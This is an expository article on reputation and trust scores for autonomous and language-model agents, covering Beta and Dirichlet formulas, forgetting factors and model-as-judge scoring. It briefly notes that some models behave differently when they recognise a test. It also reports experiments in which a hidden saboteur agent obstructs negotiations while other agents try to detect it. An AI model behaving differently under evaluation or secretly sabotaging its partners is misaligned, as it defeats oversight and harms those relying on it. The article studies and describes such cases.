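# Reputation scores as a trust mechanism among autonomous agents

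## What is a reputation score, and why would an autonomous agent need one?

A reputation score is a number or label that summarises what others believe about a participant in a market or community, based on its past conduct. Auction sites and online shops have shown such scores to human buyers since the 1990s. Researchers have designed scores for autonomous agents for almost as long. These agents are programs that choose their own actions to pursue a goal, either for themselves or for a person or firm. The subject has become more practical now that agents spend money. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) relays a statement by Meta that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent and that purchases averaged over $200. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an emerging layer of the economy in which agents deal with each other "at scales and speeds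 beyond direct human oversight".

Suppose a small importer asks its buying agent to have a machine manual translated by the next morning. Two selling agents offer to do the job at the same price, paid in advance, and the buying agent has never dealt with either. It cannot judge the translation before paying, and perhaps not afterwards, since a wrong instruction may go unnoticed until a customer follows it. One seller has a score of 4.9 out of 5 from six past customers. The other has 4.7 from nine hundred. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, treat the level of a score and its confidence, meaning the amount of evidence behind it, as separate quantities, because the same score can be worth very different amounts of business depending on its confidence.

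### Why the buyer cannot simply inspect the sellers

If the sellers were short programs with published code, the buying agent could read what each program does instead of relying on scores. But many agents now run on models that learned their behaviour in training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model's outputs do well against some objective. The trained model contains no line of code that specifies how the agent will treat a customer who cannot check the work, and the objective usually captures only part of what the developer wanted. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Tests before release do not reliably predict later behaviour, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

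An agent's instructions are another source of doubt. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models markets in which buyers and sellers both delegate to agents under limits they set, such as a seller's revenue target or a buyer's spending cap. Two copies of the same model working for different owners can therefore treat the same customer differently. The other party may also have no way to confirm who or what is behind a transaction, a more basic problem that Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, raises in *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026).

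An outsider who can't see an agent's weights or instructions can still use its past conduct as evidence of how it will behave. That evidence is far from perfect, because an owner can swap the model or rewrite the instructions overnight and keep the agent's name.

### Trust and reputation

Most formal models treat trust as a probability. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) uses the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition, in which trust is a truster's estimate of how likely a trustee is to perform an action on which the truster's welfare depends. The estimate always applies to a particular kind of task, because an agent that translates reliably may be bad at bookkeeping.

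Trust in this sense is an estimate of reliability, which is separate from the decision to rely on someone. Jøsang gives the example of an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. A person who thinks the rope might snap refuses to use it in a fire drill but, with the same doubts, climbs down it in a real fire because the alternatives are worse. Similarly, a buying agent that puts a seller's reliability at 0.9 might hire the seller for the manual but not for a job where one mistake would bankrupt the importer.

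The economist Oliver Williamson objected in 1993 that "trust" adds nothing to economic analysis, because reliability, utility and risk already cover what it describes. Jøsang answers that those concepts leave open how to collect the evidence, process it and get it to whoever has to decide, and that trust and reputation systems exist to do this. Jøsang more or less concedes Williamson's point about the definition but defends the need for these systems, which is the part that matters to the buying agent.

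An agent's reputation is what others believe about it based on its past conduct, including its conduct towards third parties. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation assessment*, distinguish trust, which a truster forms from its own dealings with a trustee, from reputation, which rests on the opinions of several agents. Jøsang's usage is a little wider, since he lets a truster combine its own experience with reports from others, and this is more convenient for agents that do both. On either usage, trust and reputation can differ. Someone who has seen a person behave well can sensibly say, "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The importer's agent has no first-hand experience of either translator, so its trust has to come from their reputations.

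### Selection and incentive

A buyer can lack two kinds of information, which the chapter *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* illustrates with Airbnb. A host may know that a flat is defective and advertise it anyway, which is a problem of hidden quality, or adverse selection. The quality of the stay may also depend on what the host does out of the guest's sight, which is a problem of hidden action, or moral hazard.

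A score helps with hidden quality by letting customers select agents based on predicted performance. A translation agent that handles Finnish badly will probably go on handling it badly, so customers who see its record can choose another. A score also helps with hidden action by changing agents' incentives. An agent that can do careful work, but could save computing costs by being careless, has a reason to take care if future customers will look at its record.

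Using a score to select agents requires only that their past conduct resemble their future conduct. Using it as an incentive requires someone who responds to the prospect of a lower score, and with an agent it is not obvious who that is. It may be the program itself, if it plans ahead or its training rewarded it for keeping a good score, or it may be the owner, who can retrain or replace the agent. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as capital. A better and longer record attracts more business, and the agent or its controller compares that future income with the one-off gain from cheating a customer, losing the record and starting again from a worse position. The threat of losing a record is a weaker deterrent when a new identity is cheap and a credible record is quick to rebuild. A score can therefore predict conduct well for years, then fail when its holder decides to give up the record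 for the gain from cheating.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study the temptation to cheat. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) includes a version that involves a trade. Two people each own a cap and prefer the other's. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap without any guarantee of getting one back.

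The translation job has the same structure if buyer and seller act without seeing each other's choice. The buyer gives up money and the seller gives up computing time. Suppose each side values what it gives up at 1 and what it hopes to receive at 2. In each cell below, the first number is the buyer's payoff and the second is the seller's.

| | Seller does the work | Seller does not do the work |
|---|---|---|
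| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the buyer pays, the seller gets 2 for working and 3 for not working. If the buyer does not pay, the seller gets 0 for working and 1 for not working. The seller does better by not working in both cases, and the same reasoning leads the buyer to keep its money, so they each get 1 when they could each have had 2. A game of this form is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for cheating a cooperative partner (3 here), R the reward for mutual cooperation (2), P the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Payment in advance does not solve the problem, because a seller that already has the money still prefers 3 to 2, and a buyer that foresees this will not pay.

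In some versions of the game, a player can also walk away for a payoff between P and R. Cheating is then no longer the best reply to every move, because leaving is better than staying with a partner that is going to cheat. But the player has to know whether its partner is that kind, so a score is useful even if it only predicts conduct.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who were studying game theory at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game of this kind one hundred times in a row. The players did not defect every time. John Nash pointed out that this result does not count against defecting in a game played only once.

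Repeated interaction allows direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner as it treated you. The best-known strategy, Tit for Tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move. According to *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (2018), such strategies succeed when the same two parties are likely to meet again but struggle in larger populations, where memory is limited and nobody can keep track of everyone. Software largely removes the memory problem but does not make repeat meetings more likely. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million possible pairs, and a given pair may well trade only once.

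Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how it treated others. A buying agent turns down a seller that cheated somebody else, so the seller has a reason to serve even a one-time customer properly. A population of ten thousand agents then needs only ten thousand records, one for each agent, instead of a history for every pair. *Stern-Judging* (2006) credits the term to Alexander and an evolutionary model of the idea to Nowak and Sigmund, and notes that Sugden and Kandori had investigated it earlier in economics. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) explains that reputation lets strangers cooperate even if they will probably not meet again, but only under a suitable social norm, the rule that turns an observed action into a new good or bad reputation.

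### From a finished job to the next decision

Every reputation system has to record outcomes, combine them, make the result available and get someone to act on it. The importer's agent helps record outcomes when it rates the finished translation. Some systems accept only success or failure, others five grades from very bad to very good, and others any number between −1 and 1. Designers usually control who may rate and when, for instance by accepting a rating only after a transaction. The resulting score can reflect only what the raters measure. If buying agents rate delivery time because it is easy to check, and ignore accuracy because it is hard, the score will show how punctual a translator is but not how accurate.

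Someone then has to combine the ratings into a score. eBay originally subtracted the negative ratings from the positive ones, and Amazon took an average, while more complex formulas estimate the probability of a good outcome. The next agent must be able to get the score before it commits its money, whether the score is published or given on request. Finally, the agent must use the score in its decision. If buying agents look up the scores but always choose the cheapest seller, the scores don't help them select good sellers or give bad ones a reason to improve.

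### Central and distributed systems

In a central system, one operator, which Jøsang calls a reputation centre, collects participants' ratings after each transaction, updates everyone's score, and shows the scores to anyone considering a deal. In a distributed system, the truster must find witnesses, agents that report their experience of a trustee to others, and combine their reports itself. Taylor and colleagues describe systems in which the truster looks for witnesses in a public directory or asks agents it already knows, which may pass the request on to their own acquaintances. The truster will often reach only some of the relevant witnesses, because a full search is impractical or impossible. However, participants do not depend on an operator, and each can give its own experience more weight than other agents' reports.

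eBay's reputation score is global, meaning that it is the same for every enquirer. Mui, Mohtashemi and colleagues argue in *Ratings in Distributed Systems* that this makes scores less useful than they could be. Their example is an expert in French cuisine who finds a French cookbook with three stars on Amazon. The rating is of little help to her because the average rater is not an expert. Mui and colleagues would rather estimate how likely a particular enquirer is to approve in a given context, since a person's reputation as a computer scientist has little to do with their reputation as a violinist.

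Jøsang starts from the opposite assumption, that the members of a community should judge a service consistently. For example, everyone agrees that a file containing a virus is bad, whatever their taste in music. Both assumptions are reasonable for the cases their proponents have in mind. A global score can reflect a fault that is bad for every customer, such as a mistranslated safety warning. But readers may disagree about whether a translation is too formal, and if a global score includes ratings of that kind, it will treat differences in taste as differences in reliability. Personalised scores have drawbacks too. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that their method raises a privacy problem because it requires agents to disclose detailed ratings to one another.

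Both central and distributed systems can produce either global or personal scores. EigenTrust, a distributed method for file-sharing networks, produces global scores by repeatedly combining trust values along chains of peers until each peer has one stable score. A central operator could use the ratings it holds to calculate a different score for each enquirer.

### Where the idea came from

Buyers on eBay and Amazon were unlikely to purchase from the same person twice. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas* compares the feedback systems on such sites to neighbours chatting over the fence in a small town. Computer scientists were also working on trust between programs, and in 1994 Marsh
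 distinguished an agent's general trust from its trust in a particular situation. Several systems for software agents appeared around 2000, including Zacharia and Maes's SPORAS, in which agents send ratings to a central authority, and Sabater and Sierra's REGRET, which gives recent dealings more weight than old ones.

Mui and colleagues complained that Zacharia and Maes had no justification for their early reputation formula beyond the intuitive appeal of its results, and that several other proposals had the same weakness. In 2007, Jøsang found that researchers usually designed their systems from scratch rather than building on each other's work.

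## How is a score calculated from an agent's past behaviour?

Most reputation scores start from the number of an agent's past jobs that turned out well, r, and the number that turned out badly, s. The formulas that combine them range from subtracting s from r to a simple statistical calculation, and different formulas can rank the same agents in different orders.

### Counts and averages

The simplest is the net count that eBay started with:

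score = r − s

The net count is easy to explain, but it mixes how well an agent behaves with how much business it does. An agent with 700 good jobs and 300 bad ones scores 400. An agent with 90 good jobs and 10 bad ones scores only 80, even though it fails on 10% of its jobs and the busier agent fails on 30%. A seller that cheats one customer in ten gains eight points with every ten deals, so its score keeps rising as long as it finds customers.

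The arithmetic mean removes the effect of volume:

score = r / (r + s)

The two agents now score 0.70 and 0.90, which is the right order. But the mean doesn't reflect how much evidence is behind it. Wang, Hang and Singh point out in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2011) that one good outcome in two gives the same score as 100 in 200, though the longer record deserves much more confidence. For the same reason, an agent with two good jobs and no bad ones gets a perfect 1.0 and outranks the agent with 90 in 100. A newcomer gets no score, because the formula divides by zero.

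### Moving averages

An exponential moving average updates the old score with each new result:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × z

Here z is the latest result, on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the old score keeps. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for GPT-4 agents that receive tasks through a blockchain. The system has to store only one number per agent, and the score reacts quickly to a change in conduct. With λ at 0.7, a score of 0.95 drops to 0.665 if the agent fails a job completely.

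The order of results now matters. From a starting score of 0.5, a success followed by a failure gives an agent 0.455, while a failure followed by a success gives it 0.545. Designers usually want this because recent conduct is often the better guide, though it is hard to choose how fast old evidence should fade. A more serious problem, which the mean shares, is that the score doesn't reflect how many jobs it is based on. An agent that starts at 0.5 passes 0.9 after five successes in a row, and its score then looks the same as that of an agent that has stayed near 0.9 for a thousand jobs.

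### The Beta score

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) treats the score as a statistical estimate. Suppose an agent does any given job well with a fixed probability p, which nobody can observe directly. Before seeing any results, another agent deciding whether to trust it regards every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the probability of one particular sequence of r good and s bad jobs is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value of p after those jobs is proportional to the same expression. Plotting this plausibility against p gives a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, which becomes narrower as the evidence grows.

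The score is the average value of p under this curve. To find it, one integrates p × pʳ(1 − p)ˢ from 0 to 1 and divides by the integral of pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. The top of the fraction is therefore (r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)!, the bottom is r! s! / (r + s + 1)!, and almost everything cancels:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The result is the same as adding one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job to the record and then taking the mean. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8, where the plain mean would be 0.875. The 0.8 is the curve's average, though they somewhat loosely call it the most likely value, which is the curve's peak at 0.875. The average is lower than the peak because the curve has a longer tail on the low side.

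| Record | Net count | Mean | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 good, 0 bad | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 90 good, 10 bad | 80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 700 good, 300 bad | 400 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Each formula ranks a different agent first. The Beta formula lowers the score of the agent with two flawless jobs because two jobs are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails one customer in five would still complete two jobs without a failure 64% of the time. A newcomer needs eight flawless jobs to get a higher Beta score than the agent with 90 successes in 100 jobs.

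That ranking depends on the assumption that every value of p was equally likely at the start, which is a poor description of many markets. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, replace it in AI-Work, a simulated labour market where language-model agents bid for jobs. Leaving aside the fading of old evidence, their formula is:

score = (r + W × a) / (r + s + W)

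The base rate a is the average result that agents have recently achieved on that kind of task, and W sets how many jobs the base rate counts for. With a at 0.5 and W at 2, this is the original Beta score. If 95% of jobs in the market go well and W is still 2, the agent with two successes scores 0.975 and the agent with 90 in 100 scores 0.90, so the order reverses again. This is sensible because a 90% success rate is below average in such a market, and a stranger is probably better. The two agents score equally at a base rate of about 0.8. A designer who uses the standard Beta score without checking the base rate may therefore be steering customers away from newcomers for no good reason.

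### Confidence

The Beta score depends partly on the amount of evidence, but doesn't show how much there is. An agent with two successes in two jobs scores 0.75, and so does one with 74 in 98. The first agent may be excellent or bad, while the second is almost certainly mediocre. A buying agent might sensibly try the first on a cheap job to find out more, but would learn little by doing the same with the second.

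Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, therefore attach a confidence value to each score. This is the probability that the agent's true p lies within a chosen margin of the score. It equals the share of the area under the Beta curve that falls within that margin on either side of the score. With a margin of 0.1, the confidence is about 0.34 for two successes out of two and about 0.98 for 74 out of 98. It is 0.2 for an agent with no record, since a fifth of all possible values lie within 0.1 of the starting score of 0.5.

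A higher confidence does not mean a higher score. Teacy and colleagues give an example in which one Beta curve has an average of 0.55 and a confidence of 0.4, while another, based on more evidence, has a lower average of 0.48 and a confidence of 0.8. In their system, a truster whose confidence falls below a set minimum asks other agents about their experience before it decides.

Confidence depends heavily on the choice of margin. Widening the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the confidence for two successes and no failures from 0.34 to 0.69 without any new evidence, so a published confidence value means little unless the operator also publishes the margin. Wang and colleagues measure certainty without a margin, as half the total area between the Beta curve and the flat line that represents complete ignorance. An agent with no record gets 0, and a single bad outcome gives 0.25. By their formula,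 a hundred outcomes that all agree give about 0.95, but a hundred that split evenly give only about 0.76, because mixed results leave more doubt about the exact value of p.

### Partial success and rating levels

Jøsang and Ismail let a rater split a single job between r and s, so a half-satisfactory job, such as an accurate but clumsy translation, adds 0.5 to each. Unlike giving no rating, this adds a full job's worth of evidence. They also let valuable transactions count for more. If a rater gives a rating v between −1 and 1, and the system gives the transaction a weight w, then r grows by w(1 + v)/2 and s by w(1 − v)/2. A rating of 0.6 on an ordinary job with a weight of 1 adds 0.8 to r and 0.2 to s. The same rating on a job with a weight of 5 adds 4 to r and 1 to s. This weighting keeps a long run of trivial jobs from dominating the score.

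Splitting jobs in this way hides how much an agent's results vary. An agent that produces ten half-good translations and one that produces five perfect and five useless ones both get r = 5, s = 5 and a Beta score of 0.5. The importer would probably prefer the consistent translator, since a useless safety manual could lead to an injury.

Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, avoid the problem by keeping a separate tally for each rating level. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution from two possible outcomes to any number k. An agent's score becomes a list of probabilities, one for each level that its next rating might take:

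probability of level i = (ratings at level i + C/k) / (all ratings + C)

C is the weight of the starting assumption, usually 2, and with two levels the formula reduces to the Beta score. On a five-level scale, an agent with five ratings at the bottom and five at the top gets a probability of 0.45 for each extreme and about 0.03 for each level between them. An agent with ten average ratings gets about 0.87 for the middle level and about 0.03 for each of the others. If the system converts these probabilities into a single number by valuing the levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, both agents again score 0.5.

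Keeping C at 2 matters when a scale has many levels. To treat every distribution over a hundred levels as equally likely initially, a designer would have to set C to 100. After an agent received a hundred identical ratings, the probability that its next rating would be the same would then be only about one half, which Jøsang and Haller call "totally counterintuitive". With C at 2, the probability is 0.98.

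### Separate scores for separate tasks

Since trust applies to a particular kind of task, a single score for everything an agent does can mislead. Chiu and colleagues give each agent a separate Beta score for each type of task and judge its bids on the score for that type. Qi and colleagues keep one overall score but add a weight for each skill. They update each weight with its own moving average, and only when the agent finishes a task that used that skill. *DART* (2026), another blockchain framework for language-model agents, also combines a reputation score with a profile of skills.

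In Qi and colleagues' system, an agent's starting weights are its own claims about its abilities. A moving average reduces the influence of each claim with every job. If λ is 0.8, a false claim still accounts for about a third of the weight after five jobs and a tenth after ten. An agent can therefore benefit for a long time from exaggerating a skill it rarely uses.

Separate scores also leave less evidence behind each score. Suppose a translator has done a hundred jobs, five in each of twenty language pairs. With a margin of 0.1, the confidence in its Finnish score is about 0.58 even if all five Finnish jobs went well, while a single score based on all hundred jobs would have a confidence above 0.99. Separate scores are worthwhile only if the agent's ability differs between tasks.

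### Scores for language-model agents

Systems for language-model agents mostly use these same formulas, but they differ in how much of the calculation they leave to a model. In some, ordinary code does all the arithmetic. Qi and colleagues calculate a result for each task as αq + δ(1 − d), where q is the quality of the work, d is the time taken as a fraction of the deadline, and the weights α and δ add up to 1. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, then updates the agent's score. *DART* also calculates scores in code, from performance on the latest task and the agent's past failure rate.

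Adding quality and speed together rewards fast but useless work. If δ is 0.3, an agent that delivers such work almost instantly still earns nearly 0.3. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for long-lived personal agents, instead multiplies its measures of success, speed, cost and audit results, so an agent that fails outright gets no credit for speed. Its reviews never rely on a single measure, which would be easier to game.

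*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of using the model itself to calculate a score. Agents negotiate a series of deals while one of them secretly tries to prevent agreement, and after each game every agent scores the others. In the first method, the model reads the transcript and counts each counterpart's positive and negative events, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained reversal. Code then turns the counts into a Beta score. Each game contributes one unit of evidence however many events the model reports, so an agent can't have an outsized effect on the score by listing dozens of them.

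In the second method, the model follows a rubric with five measures of obstructive behaviour, including how often a party's rejection defeated a deal that was one vote short. The model chooses the weights, calculates the result and updates a moving average itself. In the third, the model decides what matters, reports a result and again uses it to update a moving average. The researchers use the model's figures as reported in both cases, so any arithmetic error affects the score.

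The experiment measured how often honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they did so about 98% of the time using free judgment and 74–77% using the rubric. With Grok 4.1 Fast, the rubric reached 95–97%, while free judgment ranged from 75% to 89%, depending on the agents' instructions. The Beta method came second with both models but never fell below 89%. An operator that doesn't know which models its participants use would therefore do well to choose the Beta method, in which agents supply the counts and code calculates the score.

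Even so, the Beta method gave the saboteur a score between 0.42 and 0.51, compared with 0.75–0.80 for honest agents, because the models reported relatively little negative evidence about it. A newcomer starts at 0.5, so an agent that saw only these scores could distinguish the saboteur from established honest agents but not from a newcomer.

A reputation can also consist of a written account with a number attached, as in RepuNet, a system for language-model agents in social dilemmas. If the importer's manual is full of diagrams, a note such as "accurate, but late whenever the source contains diagrams" would help it more than a score of 0.8. But no formula can average nine hundred notes, so something, most likely another model, has to summarise them, and what it leaves out can affect the next customer's decision.

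### Who decides that an outcome was good?

All these calculations start with a judgment of each job. Teacy and colleagues count a job as a success if the trustee fulfilled its contract, but they note that the two parties may disagree about whether it did. Jøsang and Ismail go further and treat every reputation as subjective, because it reflects the views of whoever gave the feedback. Software can check some jobs, for instance by running tests on code, but it can't determine whether a translation reads well.

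Some systems also accept evidence that doesn't come from customers. In AI-Work, an agent that trains takes a benchmark test, and the result counts towards its score in the same way as paid work. This lets an agent improve its reputation without serving anyone, although Chiu and colleagues themselves say that benchmark results are often only weakly related to performance on real jobs. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* takes a stricter approach, basing the score on verified outcomes and putting unverified claims in a separate channel with less weight.

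A language model can judge every job, including work that simple tests can't assess. But its mistakes don't cancel out as the number of jobs grows, because the same model tends to repeat them. Suppose it approves all good translations and a fifth of the bad ones. An agent that does 70% of its jobs well will end up with a score near 0.76. After a thousand jobs the confidence will be close to 1, because the formula measures how precisely the approval rate is known, not whether the verdicts are right.

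The judge's standards may also shift. When Sarker and colleagues let models choose their own criteria, the models changed the weights between consecutive games in at least 98% of cases, and moved about 30% of the total weight to different kinds of behaviour. An agent's score could therefore rise because its conduct changed or because the judge's criteria did.

The same experiments offer little evidence that models go easy on copies of themselves. Grok caught a Gemini saboteur more often than a Grok one, but so did Gemini, which suggests that Grok was better at hiding its intentions.

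Sarker and colleagues take precautions in the Beta method that would also suit other systems that use a model as judge. They tell the model to count each event once and to ignore its own stake in the deal. They also tell it to disregard its earlier trust in the other party, because an old score that influences the new verdict is counted twice. The model must cite the negotiation rounds that support its counts, so anyone who doubts a score can check those rounds.

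## How do the frequency and age of interactions affect a score?

The Beta score assumes that an agent's reliability never changes. If that is true, a job from three years ago is as informative as one from yesterday, and every additional job makes the score more accurate. The gain slows as the record grows, because halving the typical error takes four times as many jobs.

But agents do change, and ratings from before a change don't measure the current agent. Discarding them makes the score more current but bases it on fewer jobs, so luck affects it more. Suppose the translator with nine hundred ratings earned eight hundred of them before its owner switched to a cheaper model. The importer's agent should use only the last hundred, but it probably doesn't know when the switch happened.

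### The forgetting factor

Jøsang and Ismail multiply both totals by a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, each time new feedback arrives:

new r = λ × old r + new positive feedback

new s = λ × old s + new negative feedback

The score is still (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), and the system needs to store only the two totals. With λ = 1 all jobs count equally, and with λ = 0 only the latest job counts. For values in between, a job's weight falls to λ after one more job, λ² after two, and so on, so the total evidence cannot exceed 1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ). This limit is the record's effective memory. With λ = 0.9 it is 10 jobs, but the latest ten carry only about 65% of the weight, and all earlier jobs share the rest.

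Suppose an agent completes 50 jobs successfully and then fails every job after that. Without forgetting, the score after n failures is 51/(52 + n), which first falls below 0.5 at the 51st failure. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the 50 successes amount to only 9.95 units of evidence when the failures start. Each failure reduces r and s by a tenth, then adds 1 to s. The score is 0.53 after six failures (r = 5.3, s = 4.7) and 0.48 after seven (r = 4.8, s = 5.2).

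| Forgetting factor | Most evidence a record can hold | Highest possible score | Failures needed to bring the score below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | no limit | approaches 1 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 100 jobs | 0.99 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 10 jobs | 0.92 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 jobs | 0.81 | 2 |

A longer good record barely delays the fall when the forgetting factor is 0.9. After 500 successes instead of 50, the fall still takes seven failures, compared with 501 without forgetting. This limits what an agent can gain by building up a good record and then cheating.

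With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the score can never exceed 11/12, or about 0.92, even after a million flawless jobs. This ceiling does little harm because it applies to every agent. Forgetting does more harm by making agents harder to tell apart. An agent that does 90% of its jobs well averages 0.83, and one that does 80% well averages 0.75, but both scores fluctuate so much that the worse agent is ahead roughly a fifth of the time, however long the two have been trading. Without forgetting, the better agent would eventually stay ahead.

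Sarker and colleagues tested the effect of the forgetting factor on their negotiating agents' Beta scores by recalculating the scores from the same logged evidence. Honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score 89.8% of the time without forgetting, 91.0% with a factor of 0.9, 89.8% with 0.7 and 86.5% with 0.5, so moderate forgetting helped a little and fast forgetting did harm. The gap between the scores of honest agents and the saboteur was widest without forgetting, at 0.296, compared with 0.271 for a factor of 0.9. This kind of check cannot show whether the agents would have negotiated differently if they had seen the recalculated scores.

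### When forgetting helps

The right amount of forgetting depends on how often agents change. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) derives a formula for the error of a Beta score with forgetting. The error is the average squared difference between the score and the true probability that the next job will succeed, once the record is long. The paper represents an agent as a hidden Markov model, which means the agent is always in one of several states that nobody else can observe. Each state has its own probability of success, and after every job the agent either stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities.

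The main example has four states, with success probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The agent stays in its current state with some probability, called its stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random. When stability is below 0.5, the agent changes so often that its latest results are a poor guide to the next one. The best policy is then to forget nothing and let the score settle at the agent's long-run average. At a stability of exactly 1, the agent never changes, so forgetting only discards good evidence. Forgetting helps when the agent changes state, but fairly rarely, because it then stays in one state long enough for others to learn about it.

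For an agent that changes state after one job in ten, the formula gives a best forgetting factor of about 0.6. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a factor of 0.9 and 0.33 without forgetting. For an agent that changes after one job in a hundred, the best factor is about 0.87, and the typical error is 0.14, compared with 0.38 without forgetting. Forgetting can therefore remove more than half of the error, but only if the designer knows roughly how often agents change.

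An earlier rule of thumb, from Buchegger and Le Boudec, sets the factor at 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of jobs over which an agent's behaviour stays the same. ElSalamouny and colleagues object that the rule gives no method for estimating m. Their formula also suggests that the rule can discount old behaviour too slowly. If m is taken as 100 for the agent that changes after one job in a hundred, the factor is 0.99 and the typical error is 0.28, twice the minimum.

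Wang and colleagues set the factor from the data. Their method treats the agent's past record as a witness and compares its predictions with each new result. Accurate predictions increase the weight of old evidence, and poor ones reduce it. On the ratings of five Amazon sellers, the method had an average error of 0.34. The best fixed factor, 0.82, had an error of 0.35, but an operator could have identified it only after seeing the results. Neither the method nor any fixed factor could predict a simulated agent that switched between good and bad service every two steps. The method did report low certainty about that agent, which would warn a customer to be careful.

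### Windows, clocks and change detectors

A fixed window counts only the last n jobs. A window of ten gives the Beta score the same ceiling as a factor of 0.9, but after a long run of successes the score falls below 0.5 at the sixth failure, compared with the seventh under the factor. Each job keeps its full weight until it leaves the window, so the score can jump when an old failure drops out, even if the agent's work has not improved.

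*DART* combines a moving average, the rate of suspicious behaviour over an agent's last five tasks, and the agent's failure rate over its whole record. In simulations, widening the window from 3 tasks to 20 raised the average time to detect a malicious agent from 6.1 rounds to 48. The most sensitive alarm setting cut the delay to 7.3 rounds but had a false-quarantine rate of 13.2%.

With a window or an ordinary forgetting factor, old results lose weight only when new ones arrive. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for weighing the answers of agents that debate a question, uses a moving average that keeps 85% of the old score at each new result and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. An agent that returns after a year therefore has the score it left with, even if its owner has since replaced the model.

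Decay by clock time avoids this. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn halves the weight of all evidence every three days, so 50 successes count for 25 after three days and about 0.05 after thirty. An idle agent's score drifts back to 0.5, the score of an agent with no history. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, instead shrinks both parameters of the Beta curve by the same proportion. An idle agent then keeps its expected score, but with less and less evidence behind it.

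The two approaches differ most for agents with bad records. In Cairn, a bad agent can recover its standing by doing nothing. Chard and colleagues saw this in simulations of agents that behave well at first and then turn bad. Such an agent got little work once its score fell, gradually regained its standing as the evidence faded, and lost it again when others gave it work. Each cycle means a failed job for somebody. Under *Deliberative Curation* the bad score would persist, which protects customers but makes it hard for an agent that has improved to get another chance.

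Steady decay also discards good evidence about agents that have not changed. A change detector is meant to discard evidence only after behavior changes. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) presents a general statistical method that was not designed for agents. Its forgetting factor stays close to 1, which preserves old evidence, while new observations resemble earlier ones. The factor drops soon after a sudden change and then recovers. This kind of detection should work best on consistent agents. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a one-in-a-million chance of failing three times in a row. One that succeeds 70% of the time has nearly a 3% chance, so three straight failures are not good evidence that it has changed.

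Trust models still rely mainly on windows and forgetting factors, according to *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). One exception it describes is RaPTaR, which runs on top of an existing trust model and monitors groups of agents for changes in behaviour.

### Rare and busy agents

Clock-based decay penalizes agents that work rarely. Cairn calculates confidence as n/(n + 3), where n is the evidence that has not yet faded, and by default it recommends only agents with a confidence of at least 0.3. With a three-day half-life, an agent that receives one perfect rating a week never has more than 1.25 units of evidence. Its confidence therefore never exceeds 0.29, and Cairn would not recommend it by default however long it kept up its perfect record, although anyone who asked for it by name would still see its score. With one perfect rating a day, its confidence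 would reach 0.62. A three-day half-life may suit a constantly used web service, but it is far too short for a specialist translator.

A poor score can also prevent an agent from adding interactions to its record. Chard and colleagues simulated a population in which some agents always gave wrong answers. When the other agents chose partners at random, the scores identified the bad agents perfectly, with an F1 (a measure of detection accuracy) of 1.00. When the others dealt only with agents above a minimum score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because the excluded agents no longer produced any evidence.

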